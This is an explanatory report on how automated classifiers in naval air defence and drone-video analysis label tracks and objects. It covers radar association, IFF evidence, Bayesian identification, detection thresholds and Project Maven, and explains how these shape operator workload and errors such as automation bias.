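# Automated classification in military command and control: effects on operator workload and error

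## What operators and automated classifiers do in a command system

A military command and control system consists of the people, sensors, computers and radios through which a commander learns what is happening and gives orders. Much of the work is sorting what the sensors detect. A warship near a busy coast may have airliners, helicopters, friendly fighters and possibly an attacker on its radar at once, and someone has to work out which is which. An automated classifier does part of this sorting by using sensor measurements to label objects as, for example, "airliner", "truck" or "hostile". An operator can then use the label, check it or reject it. The classifier's accuracy alone does not determine how often the operator and classifier together identify objects correctly, or how hard the operator has to work to do so.

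### From a radar return to a decision

A single radar echo is weak evidence of an aircraft, since birds and weather produce echoes too. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, by Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, describes US Navy systems of 1994 that match repeated detections over time to form a track, the system's running record of one object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. Ships pass tracks to one another, so an aircraft may appear on one ship's screen because another ship's radar found it. The shared picture often reaches beyond 300 nautical miles and may hold more than 100 aircraft at once.

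The track appears in the ship's operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information centre. About 35 people staffed the one aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* (1988). The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system built around a powerful air-search radar. On such ships, the sailor at that radar was typically 21 years old, and the officer directing the fight was about 27.

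The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated course for junior officers, lists the jobs on an older generation of equipment. An air detector-tracker follows aircraft, and an identification operator tries to identify them. A supervisor oversees both operators and is responsible for the accuracy of the contact data. The electronic warfare supervisor listens for radar emissions and immediately reports any that are threatening. All of this information goes to the tactical action officer, who represents the captain in fighting the ship, makes the main evaluation and usually has authority to release weapons. The ship's weapons coordinator passes any order to fire to the missile or gun team.

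Detection is noticing that an object is there. Classification is deciding what type of object it is, such as a twin-engined jet, and identification is deciding whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Military usage is looser. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for air defence, uses "identification" for both the process of establishing whether a contact is friend or foe and the result, which it also calls "classification".

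One source of evidence is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. According to the air warfare sheet of the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an aircraft that does not reply may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a faulty transponder. US doctrine separates positive identification, which uses evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or the aircraft's point of origin, from procedural identification, which depends on whether the aircraft follows airspace rules. An aircraft that keeps to the prescribed routes, altitudes and times counts as friendly, while one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it.

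Gathering evidence about a track takes effort. On the consoles of 1994, an operator had to "hook" a track (select it with a trackball and press a button) to see a text readout with its altitude, then keep watching that number to learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Other evidence was not on the console. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor aboard the Vincennes in 1988 checked the published airline schedule for a flight matching an unknown track and reported that there was none; the room was dark, two time zones were involved, and the flight was late.

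Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), studied how experienced US Navy personnel put such evidence together. Their subjects had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs aboard Aegis ships. They drew on 18 cues overall but typically consulted 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. Six mattered most: where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an airlane, and the signature of its radar. The subjects began with a guess about the kind of aircraft, rather than adding up points from zero. They then compared the cues with the values they expected for that kind, starting with the weightiest. The better the fit, the lower the threat rating. An unexpected value in just one of the six main cues could change the rating.

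When data conflicted with their first guess, people in Liebhaber and Feher's studies made the data fit, and in about 36% of such cases they supplied an explanation for the mismatch. Liebhaber and Feher found no one who abandoned the first guess. The studies did not cover where that guess comes from. A natural inference is that a label already on the screen could supply it, and that a wrong label would then be hard to correct.

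Operators do all this while also watching every other aircraft in their area, listening to several voice channels and preparing reports, in a room with more than 20 consoles. Workload is the demand of the task relative to what the operator can handle at that moment, so the same air picture can be a light load for one person and too much for another. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a simulated control station for Tomahawk cruise missiles where operators did markedly worse when supervising 16 missiles than when supervising 8 or 12.

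Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers usually treat these as three levels, and an operator can lose one while keeping another. For example, an operator may see an unknown track and work out that it is a fighter, but not that it will be within missile range in two minutes. Good awareness does not guarantee a good decision, and Cummings and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how closely the two are related.

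The tactical action officer now has a track, a provisional identity and some sense of how far to trust it. The officer can fire, raise the ship's readiness, warn the aircraft or send a fighter to investigate. If a fighter is sent, an air intercept controller guides the pilot towards the contact. Most public descriptions of the operations room are decades old, but at least the controller's job still exists. Seapower (2025) reported on a US Navy controller credited with supervising six confirmed drone kills from the destroyer USS Spruance.

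### The same work on drone video

An analyst watching drone video also has to detect, classify and identify objects. Video analytics, meaning software that finds, labels and follows objects in images, may draw a box around something on a road (detection) and mark it as a truck (classification). The analyst often cannot tell from the video alone whether the truck belongs to the enemy (identification), and needs other reports, such as intercepted communications or a record of where the truck has been.

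Newer systems combine those reports. The US military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help find targets, and US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). It is a decision-support system, which is software that offers a label, ranking or recommendation that a person can accept or reject.

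*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical strike decision. Intelligence analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepts, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station, and the revised plan involves a weapon with a larger blast. The commander and a legal officer weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. By the time the commander reviews the plan, software has already chosen which targets to list, ranked them and estimated the civilian harm.

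### Four stages that software can take over

The word "automated" does not specify which part of the work a system's software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the field its usual way to specify this. It divides a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different extent.

| Stage | Example in an operations room | What the operator still has to do |
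| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Software highlights a contact | Work out what it is and whether it matters |
| Analysing information | Software suggests the label "military jet" | Check the label and choose a response |
| Recommending a decision | Software proposes engaging a particular track | Accept, change or refuse the proposal |
| Acting | The system fires unless someone stops it | Notice a mistake and stop it in time |

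The boundaries between the stages are less clear than the table's rows imply. Software that highlights a contact must already have done some analysis, because it has singled out one object as more interesting than the rest. A suggested label belongs to the second stage only if it just describes the contact, as "military jet" does. The label "hostile" comes close to a recommendation, since it may have consequences under the rules of engagement.

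The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. It rises when software takes on a later stage of that work or does more within one stage. The Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, is an example of the second. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, an arrangement engineers call management by consent. In its automatic mode, called management by exception, the computer's decision stands unless the operator vetoes it in time. The hardware, target and crew can be the same in both modes.

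Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. An identification operator with a classifier does less sorting but must now also judge the classifier. Skill at sorting may or may not prepare the operator for this new task.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any detector, human or machine, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. If a hostile aircraft is present and the detector raises an alarm, that is a hit; if it stays silent, a miss. An alarm with nothing hostile there is a false alarm, and silence with nothing hostile there is a correct rejection. Two rates summarise the performance:

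- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

A classifier typically computes a score for each object and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile aircraft but also flags more harmless ones, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are hard to interpret separately.

When real targets are rare, even a classifier with good hit and false-alarm rates can give the operator mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 hostile and 1,000 harmless aircraft pass a ship over some months, and that the classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It produces 9 hits, 1 miss, 50 false alarms and 950 correct rejections. Only 9 of the 59 alarms, about 15%, are real, so an operator who doubts any given alarm will usually be right. The one hostile aircraft that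 the classifier missed is among the 951 tracks with no alarm.

### When the operator adds an error or lets one through

A machine's miss does no harm if the operator catches it, so psychologists needed terms for errors that the operator and machine make together. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who were researching automated aids in aircraft cockpits, coined "automation bias" to mean relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on that research, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

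An omission error is a failure to notice or act on something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a small drone comes in low from the landward side and the software raises no alarm. The drone's track is on the display the whole time, but the operator is moving from one highlighted contact to the next and never selects it.

A commission error is acting on a wrong label or recommendation. For example, the software marks an approaching aircraft as hostile, and the operator passes that label up the chain of command even though a valid friendly IFF reply is available. Skitka counts this as a commission error whether the operator never looked at the reply or saw it and discounted it. The difference matters to a designer, because a clearer display might prevent only the first.

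Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects machine advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, the software correctly labels a climbing track as an airliner, but the operator, who has just heard a warning of an air attack, distrusts the label and reports a fighter. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, as a real case. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Whether Aegis ever made that identification is disputed, so the case is a poor example for learning the concept.

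A single mistake does not prove a bias. An operator with no other information who follows an aid that is right 94 times in 100 will sometimes be wrong, even though following it was sensible. Skitka designed the first experiment in the report around this difficulty. In it, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flight task, some of them with a monitoring aid. Those with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate, so they had no good reason to believe the aid over a gauge. Operations rooms rarely have an instrument known to be always right, which makes it harder to say after a real incident whether the operator trusted the machine too much or relied on it reasonably and was unlucky.

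### What "a human makes the decision" leaves open

Armed forces commonly respond to concerns about automation by saying that a person authorises the use of force. A 2026 handbook from the US counter-drone task force firmly distinguishes automation of routine tasks from autonomy, and does not treat the software as a system that decides what to engage, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. This restricts automation in the fourth stage but not in the first three.

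The tactical action officer sees a symbol with an identity attached, not the radar echo itself. An operator may have assigned that identity after checking five cues or by accepting a suggestion, or the system may have assigned it without an operator. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can assign identities automatically, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "no man in the loop". The Joint Chiefs say this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake. US doctrine also lets operators extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, so a single wrong label can spread. An officer who personally orders an engagement on this basis has legally made the decision, but may have contributed very little to the judgement that the target was hostile.

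Staff numbers also matter. Kahn and colleagues report that American units with Maven and twenty people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff. Some of those two thousand were presumably doing clerical work that could be dropped without loss, but some of the work must have been checking, and twenty people cannot each do a hundred times as much checking.

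Operators can also contribute a great deal, even when the classifier is capable. An officer who has spoken to the pilot by radio, or who knows that the evening flight is running late, has evidence that the software lacks, and refusing to fire on those grounds may be very valuable. Deciding to refuse takes time, though, and some systems allow very little. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless the operator vetoes the launch, so an operator who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect agreed to it. Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds, which they consider too short to rule out a false target or to check by other means whether the aircraft is friendly.

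## How a combat system classifies a radar track

A combat system calculates the identity shown beside a track on an operator's screen in several steps. Software determines which radar returns come from real objects, which returns belong to the same object, how that object is moving, which evidence about identity belongs with it, and what label the evidence supports. A mistake at one step carries over into the next, and the operator usually can't detect it from the final label. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes most of these steps as US Navy ships carry them out.

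### From echoes to a track

A radar receiver picks up noise and clutter along with aircraft, so the software keeps only returns above a set strength. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faint targets, such as small drones. A few echoes from waves, rain or birds will line up closely enough between sweeps to look like a moving object. Designers can suppress these false tracks by requiring several detections before a track appears on the display, but this also delays the appearance of a real missile.

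The software next matches each new return to a track, which engineers call association. It predicts where each tracked object should be and looks for a return nearby. A lone airliner is easy to follow, but association is harder when aircraft fly close together or turn sharply, when the radar updates slowly, or when its measurements are inaccurate. If an airliner and a fighter cross, the software may assign each one's returns to the other's track. Both tracks still look smooth and keep their earlier identities, so each aircraft now carries the other's label.

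Association can also fail by duplicating or dropping a track. A return that lies too far from any prediction may start a second track for an aircraft that already has one, so the operator sees two aircraft. If several sweeps miss the aircraft, the software may drop its track. The aircraft may then reappear on the display a minute later under a new track number, with no record of where it came from or who identified it.

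Each matched return also updates the estimate of the object's motion. In its simplest form the update is:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the radar puts an aircraft 100 metres from its predicted position. A gain of 0.2 moves the estimate 20 metres towards the measurement, and a gain of 0.8 moves it 80. The small gain gives the better estimate if the 100 metres were measurement noise, but the large one is better if the aircraft had begun to turn. According to Bath, most combat systems therefore process the same measurements with small gains to predict a distant intercept point and with large gains to match returns to tracks. Any judgement of identity that depends on whether an aircraft is turning or descending is subject to the same trade-off. A small gain can show a diving aircraft as level for some time after the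 dive begins.

Operators do not reliably catch tracking errors. In *Lessons Learned from Application of Software Agent and Decision Support Technologies*, McFadden reports Canadian laboratory experiments in which participants followed simulated targets using an automatic tracker. Participants followed faint targets more consistently with a tracker that held 90–100% of its assigned targets than with one that held 70–80%. But the percentage of tracking errors was also higher with the more consistent tracker, because it continued an error until someone corrected it. McFadden attributes this more to errors being hard to see than to complacency, since participants knew how many targets there were but had no indication when an error had occurred. The task was generic and much simpler than monitoring a ship's air picture.

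### Attaching evidence to the right track

Radar measures where an object is and how it moves. Most evidence of identity comes from other sources, and the software or an operator must match each piece to a track.

A ship's electronic warfare equipment can often recognise the type of radar an aircraft carries from its emissions, but the receiver is passive and gives a direction with little idea of range. A fighter's radar detected to the north-east could therefore belong to any track on that bearing. Matthews, Rehak and McFadden (2007), in *Final Report on Human Factors Research Conducted under the COMDAT Technology Demonstrator*, summarise interviews with naval experts about how crews of Canada's Halifax-class frigates recognise contacts. The hard parts were matching emissions to radar tracks and judging context. If a fighter's radar is wrongly matched to an airliner on the same bearing,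 it becomes strong but false evidence that the airliner is a fighter.

An IFF reply is easier to match, but friendly aircraft do not always send one. Because of this problem, a US military requirements council ordered stronger procedures in 2001 for Mode 4, an encrypted query that only suitably equipped military aircraft can answer. The resulting manual, ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), covers situations that hinder the use of Mode 4.

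The flight path provides more evidence, but an airliner may leave its air route to avoid a thunderstorm, and an attacker may follow an air route. Ships broadcast their name, type and course through the civilian Automatic Identification System (AIS), but anyone can fake the broadcast. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller) describes an Airbus system that checks AIS messages against stored records. If they don't match, the system alerts the operator, who can discard the broadcast or mark the vessel as a fake.

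Evidence that arrives late is harder to match to a track. If a photograph shows a vessel as it was twenty minutes ago, the software must find the track that was at that position then and check whether it has come close to another track since. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) proposes keeping a history of every period in which two tracks were hard to tell apart. If a hostile aircraft and a civilian one cross and then separate, Farrell's software gives both tracks the same ambiguous identity, because either track could be either aircraft. If later evidence shows that one is civilian, the software can infer that the other is hostile.

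The inference could save time, but it depends completely on the identities assigned before the crossing. If the "hostile" aircraft had really been a second airliner, clearing one of the two would wrongly mark the other as hostile.

Farrell also describes how software can match a new track to one that the system dropped. It first checks whether the lost object could have reached the new position in the time available, then whether the identity evidence agrees. After a match, the new track inherits the old one's history, including its point of origin. Origin was one of the six cues that mattered most to the Aegis personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's studies, so a wrong match could mislead even a careful operator.

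### Fixed rules

The simplest way to classify a track is to write rules in advance for which combinations of evidence justify which label. Bath reports that US Navy combat systems store these rules as "doctrine". Before a mission, people set down who the likely enemy is, what weapons it has and how an attack would probably develop. Identification doctrine then specifies what further evidence the system needs to identify a target conclusively. The two main systems Bath covers are Aegis, on cruisers and destroyers, and the Ship Self-Defense System, on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. In 2020 neither did much to combine context and intelligence numerically with the ship's own sensor data.

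*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) gives an example of a verbal rule that permits an engagement only if a visual sighting or the aircraft's radar signature indicates a hostile and neither IFF nor the command network indicates a friend. Ralston, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, names Aegis and the Army's Patriot as systems with built-in identification rules.

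A commander can read such a rule, approve it and predict what it will do. But it contains hidden assumptions about how reliable each source is, how many aircraft are hostile and how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, it treats a silent transponder the same whether 1% or 50% of friendly aircraft are silent. There are also too many possible rules to compare by hand. Ralston's example has four sources with two or three possible outputs each, which makes 54 combinations of evidence. A rule labels each combination "hostile" or "friend", so there are 2⁵⁴ possible rules, more than 10 quadrillion.

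### Bayesian combination

Bayesian software replaces the list of rules with probabilities. In the military standard Bodenmüller describes, each source supplies a declaration, such as "no IFF reply". The software looks up how probable that declaration is for each kind of object, for example an enemy military aircraft or a neutral civilian one. For each kind, it multiplies the probabilities from all the sources together, and then by the "force mix ratio", an estimate of how common that kind is in the area. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the probability of each possible identity.

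The software then chooses a label using a "loss table", which sets a penalty for applying each label to each kind of object. It proposes the label with the lowest expected penalty. A system can have several loss tables, such as one for peacetime and one for a period of tension. A track can therefore change from "unknown" to "suspect" because someone raised the alert state, even though the aircraft has done nothing new. An operator who assumes the label describes only the aircraft would not know this.

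Ralston worked through the consequences using invented figures for sensor performance and invented penalties for each outcome, with the largest penalty for shooting at a friend. When 90% of aircraft were friendly, the policy with the lowest penalty was to declare "hostile" only if the evidence was at least 81 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. Only 13% of hostile aircraft met that standard, while 65% received the label "unknown, assume enemy" and 9% received "friend".

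When 99% of aircraft were friendly, the policy with the lowest expected loss was never to declare anything hostile. In Ralston's figures, a missing IFF reply was 2.25 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friend. The corresponding ratios were 6 for a hostile radar signature, 5 for a hostile visual sighting and 4 for a hostile report from the network. Multiplying the four gives a maximum combined ratio of 270, but the ratio needed to declare an aircraft hostile rises from 81 to about 890 when 99% of aircraft are friendly.

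Better evidence can reduce misclassification. When Ralston added three more imperfect sources and set the system to catch half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%. That improvement required the new sources to be independent of the old ones.

Bayesian software can also give badly wrong answers when the true answer is not on its list. Farrell illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. One doctor thinks a headache is 99% likely to be a migraine and 1% a stroke, while another thinks it is 99% likely to be an allergy and 1% a stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both allow, so multiplying their probabilities makes it certain. A combat system could likewise classify an unfamiliar drone as a missile with certainty. Farrell's alternative, the transferable belief model, would assign 99.99% to "something that neither doctor considered".

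The puzzle is less damaging to Bayesian methods than it looks, because the absurd result comes from each doctor giving the other's favoured diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given it 0.1% instead, the probability of a stroke would be about 5%. Designers can also add a catch-all entry to the list, such as Bodenmüller's "other air target". They still have to specify in advance how such an object would appear to each sensor, which is hard to do for something nobody has seen.

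Bodenmüller reported in 2018 that airborne reconnaissance systems and various naval and ground-based air defence systems already used the standard Bayesian identification process. There is little evidence of how well it works. Bodenmüller published no test results, citing military restrictions, and said only that the output met operators' expectations. The Canadian frigate study gives some reason for caution about what such software adds, because it found little use for a related method, Dempster–Shafer, in the routine identification of a single contact. The crews' difficulties were with association and context, which the software did not handle. Matthews and colleagues thought the software might still help a crew that was overloaded or looking elsewhere.

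### What a flag and a silent transponder are worth

An invented example shows how much the meaning of a label depends on factors outside the classifier. Suppose that one track in 200 is hostile and, for simplicity, that the rest are friendly aircraft that should reply to an IFF query. The classifier flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the friendly ones. The ship then queries each flagged track, and 99% of the hostile ones do not reply. The table shows the results for 20,000 tracks.

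| Tracks | Hostile | Friendly | Share that are hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Flagged | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Flagged and silent, if 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply | 94 | 20 | 83% |
| Flagged and silent, if half of friendly aircraft fail to reply | 94 | 199 | 32% |

The same calculation is shorter using odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies these odds by 47.5, because it is that many times as likely for a hostile track as for a friendly one (95% ÷ 2%). A failure to reply multiplies them by a further 19.8 if 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply (99% ÷ 5%), but by only 1.98 if half of them do (99% ÷ 50%).

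In both of the last two rows of the table, the operator sees a flagged track that does not answer. Whether the track is probably hostile or probably friendly depends on the state of other aircraft's transponders, which the display does not show. A failure rate of one half is plausible near a busy coast, where most harmless aircraft could be silent because civilian airliners do not answer encrypted military queries. The proportion of hostile aircraft matters just as much. During a raid in which half of all tracks are hostile, a track would be 98% likely to be hostile based on the flag alone.

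Multiplying the odds is valid only if the flag and the silent transponder are independent among aircraft of the same true identity. For example, wrongly flagged friendly aircraft must be no more likely than other friendly aircraft to have a silent transponder. This condition fails if the classifier already uses IFF as an input. Suppose that it does, and that 80% of the 398 wrongly flagged aircraft are silent, compared with 5% of all friendly aircraft. About 318 of the flagged, silent tracks are then friendly, and hostile aircraft make up 23% of that group. An operator who assumed independence would estimate 83%.

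Independence can also fail without any flaw in the software. Battle damage may disable a friendly fighter's transponder and also force the pilot to return off the approved route. A classifier that uses flight paths would then flag the same friendly aircraft that cannot reply to identification signals.

### Learned classifiers in service and on trial

A learned classifier gets its settings from labelled examples, while the other methods use written rules or a table of probabilities. It can pick up patterns nobody thought to write down, but it may do badly on objects unlike its examples. Its score can also mislead if hostile aircraft were much more common in the training data than they are around the ship.

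Aegis now includes some machine learning. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) explains that specialists ashore analyse data from ships' missions to update the "weights" files, which hold the learned settings. One purpose is to help the radar distinguish threats from other tracks. The work used to take weeks by hand and now takes hours. Lockheed Martin is still developing equipment to do this work aboard ship. The company publishes no error rates, and its account does not show that learned software has replaced doctrine in deciding which tracks are friendly or hostile.

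A machine-learning tool has entered service in the Royal Air Force's Multi-Domain Mission Support System, which is also installed on the Royal Navy's two aircraft carriers. According to Thales' *From concept to operational service*, the system's behavioural alerts previously followed fixed rules. The new tool builds a model of normal shipping from limited operational data and highlights vessels that depart from it. Thales mentions aircraft tracks only as a possible extension. An unusual track is not necessarily hostile, since a trawler with engine trouble may stand out too. The tool may also miss an attacker who imitates routine traffic.

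Other learned classifiers were still being tested in 2026. In February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a test flight in which a model on an F-35 fighter sorted out confusing radar emissions and put its own identification on the pilot's display. Trimble, in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, describes the flight as a company-led demonstration. Lockheed Martin calls the new identification "independent". But if it uses the same intercepted signals as the aircraft's existing software, agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than the word suggests.

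Engineers also used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. This speed is useful against an enemy who changes radars often, but if the tool mislabels a friendly emitter, engineers have little time to discover the error before the next flight's model repeats it.

The US Navy also tried rapid retraining on sonar at the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, where operators retrained a classifier on new sounds in minutes and sent its results to a helicopter and the fleet (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Plans for Saab's GlobalEye radar aircraft, which can follow up to 1,000 targets, are at an earlier stage. Saab and the AI company Cohere signed a non-binding agreement in March 2026 to run pilot projects, according to Army Recognition's *Saab and Cohere launch AI upgrade for GlobalEye early warning aircraft*. The intended uses include automatic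 classification of objects.

### Sharing the label over a data link

Ships and aircraft exchange tracks over data links such as Link 16, and each unit must merge the tracks it receives with those from its own sensors. Bath explains why this is difficult. Units built at different times use different rules for numbering and identifying tracks, and describe the accuracy of their data differently. Some messages arrive late or not at all. If two ships' sensors are slightly misaligned, each ship places the same aircraft at a different point, and the shared picture may show two aircraft, perhaps with one labelled "friend" and the other "unknown".

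The US services measure these faults. Under their standards for a shared air picture, they check whether it contains spurious tracks, whether any object carries conflicting identities, and whether all units hold the same track with the same number, position and identity. Software can remove some of the faults. Army Recognition reports that GlobalEye already has an engine that merges inputs from several sensors and reduces duplicate tracks. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin used a simulated environment to demonstrate a prototype for the defence of Guam that combines data from several weapon systems into one air picture, analyses it with AI and recommends which targets to engage (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

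All units can agree on a picture that is wrong. Bodenmüller points out that links such as Link 16 send a track's final identity without the basis for it, so the receiving unit cannot judge how reliable the identification is. Ralston warns that a report from the network may rest on an earlier query by the same kind of sensor the receiver uses, in which case the report and the receiver's own result are not independent.

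In the invented example, Ship A finds a flagged, silent track in an area where half of friendly transponders fail, so the track has a 32% chance of being hostile. Ship B has the same type of classifier and also finds the track flagged and silent. If B treats A's findings as separate evidence, it calculates a 98% chance that the aircraft is hostile. But a broken transponder would be silent to both ships and an odd flight path would look odd to both, so B's observations may have added almost nothing and the 98% may be far too high.

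Bodenmüller recommends sending the underlying likelihoods instead of the label. Ship B's crew could then see that A's label relied on a missing IFF reply. That alone would not prevent the mistake, because the standard process multiplies likelihoods from sources of the same type, including those received from other units. Unless the software or an operator recognises that both ships have queried the same broken transponder, B's result will still be 98%.

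## How video analytics finds and labels objects, and how it has performed in use

A video frame is a grid of coloured dots called pixels, about two million of them in a high-definition image. It comes with no track, range or transponder reply, so software called an object detector has to work out from the pixels alone that some of them form a truck. Much of the public evidence about how well detectors work in war comes from Project Maven, an American programme.

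### From a frame to a labelled box

A detector is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings. To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box. A training program then runs the network on those images and gradually adjusts the settings until the network's boxes come close to the ones people drew.

In use, the network turns each frame into many candidate boxes, often thousands. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, and a score between 0 and 1 for every label on a fixed list. One box might score 0.81 for "truck", 0.12 for "car" and 0.02 for "building". If the list has no entry for "tractor", the network can only label a tractor as a truck or another listed object, or fail to detect it.

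The software normally draws several candidate boxes around the same truck, so it then removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical limit is about one half. If two trucks park close together, the software may delete the second truck's box as a duplicate of the first.

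The software then drops every box whose score is below a threshold, and the analyst sees the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, a truck that scores 0.49 gets no box, just like a bare patch of road. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the box is right only if engineers have confirmed, on images like the ones now coming in, that 80% of boxes with that score are right.

The software follows an object by linking its boxes from frame to frame, much as a combat system links radar returns into a track. It also has to correct for the drone's own movement, and it can compare colour and shape. The errors resemble those in radar tracking. A car that passes under trees may reappear with a new track number and no history, and two cars that cross may swap numbers.

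As with radar, requiring several detections removes some false tracks, such as a shadow that resembles a person in a single frame. Linking detections across frames also lets the software keep a box around a truck when the truck's score drops for a few frames. But agreement between frames is weak evidence that a label is right. Thirty consecutive frames contain nearly the same pixels, so if a water tank looks like a rocket launcher in the first frame, it probably will in the rest.

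### What the threshold does to the analyst's screen

Suppose, for illustration, that a day of drone video contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are relevant, such as military vehicles among ordinary traffic. The same detector gives very different results at two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant objects flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Relevant objects missed | 10 | 30 |
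| False alarms | 99 | about 10 |
| Flags for the analyst to review | 189 | about 80 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 48% | 88% |
| Share of all 10,000 objects handled correctly | 98.9% | 99.6% |

Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 90 out of 189 at the low threshold.

The better threshold depends on the task. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 109 flags, of which only 20 are right. If an analyst needs half a minute for each flag, finding those 20 extra vehicles takes nearly an hour more work. That hour is worthwhile if the vehicles are missile launchers about to fire, but perhaps not if they are parked supply lorries.

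Misses are harder to correct than false alarms, which an analyst can reject by looking at them. The 30 vehicles missed at the high threshold are scattered among about 9,920 unflagged objects, and people tend to search less carefully where software has marked nothing.

The last row of the table, which many people would call "accuracy", is almost useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly. It would score 99%, higher than the low threshold, which finds 90 of the 100 vehicles. The figures also change if frames are counted instead of objects. A truck in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames, so a detector that boxes it in 30 of them would score 10% if frames are counted and 100% if trucks are counted.

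### Why accuracy falls in new surroundings

A network learns whatever features distinguish the labelled objects in its training images from everything else, including features nobody meant it to use. If most of the people in those images are walking across pale dust, a dark shape on pale ground may become part of the pattern for "person", and that pattern fits badly in a forest. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book about Project Maven, describes models with a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle.

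According to the same review, the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Missing a wrecked tank may do no harm, but labelling it as intact could lead someone to attack it again. Decoys are a harder problem because a good inflatable tank looks like the tanks the network was trained to recognise, so more training images of real tanks would not help much.

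In unfamiliar surroundings, real targets may score lower and fall below the threshold, while odd-looking rocks or huts may score higher and rise above it. The threshold that engineers chose using the old images then gives a different mix of misses and false alarms from the one they wanted. An analyst will notice extra false alarms. But if recall on 100 vehicles falls from 70% to 30%, the software fails to box 40 more of them, and the analyst sees only fewer boxes on the screen.

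The usual remedy for a detector that has got worse is to retrain its network on local images. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images, which would take one person about four weeks of full-time work at a minute per image. Someone also has to notice the drop in performance. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes US soldiers who saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Those soldiers had ready access to the developers, which many units lack.

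### Project Maven and what its users see

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. The military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Much of the project's public history comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and notes that it draws on hundreds of interviews, though some of the insiders may have given Manson a curated version of events.

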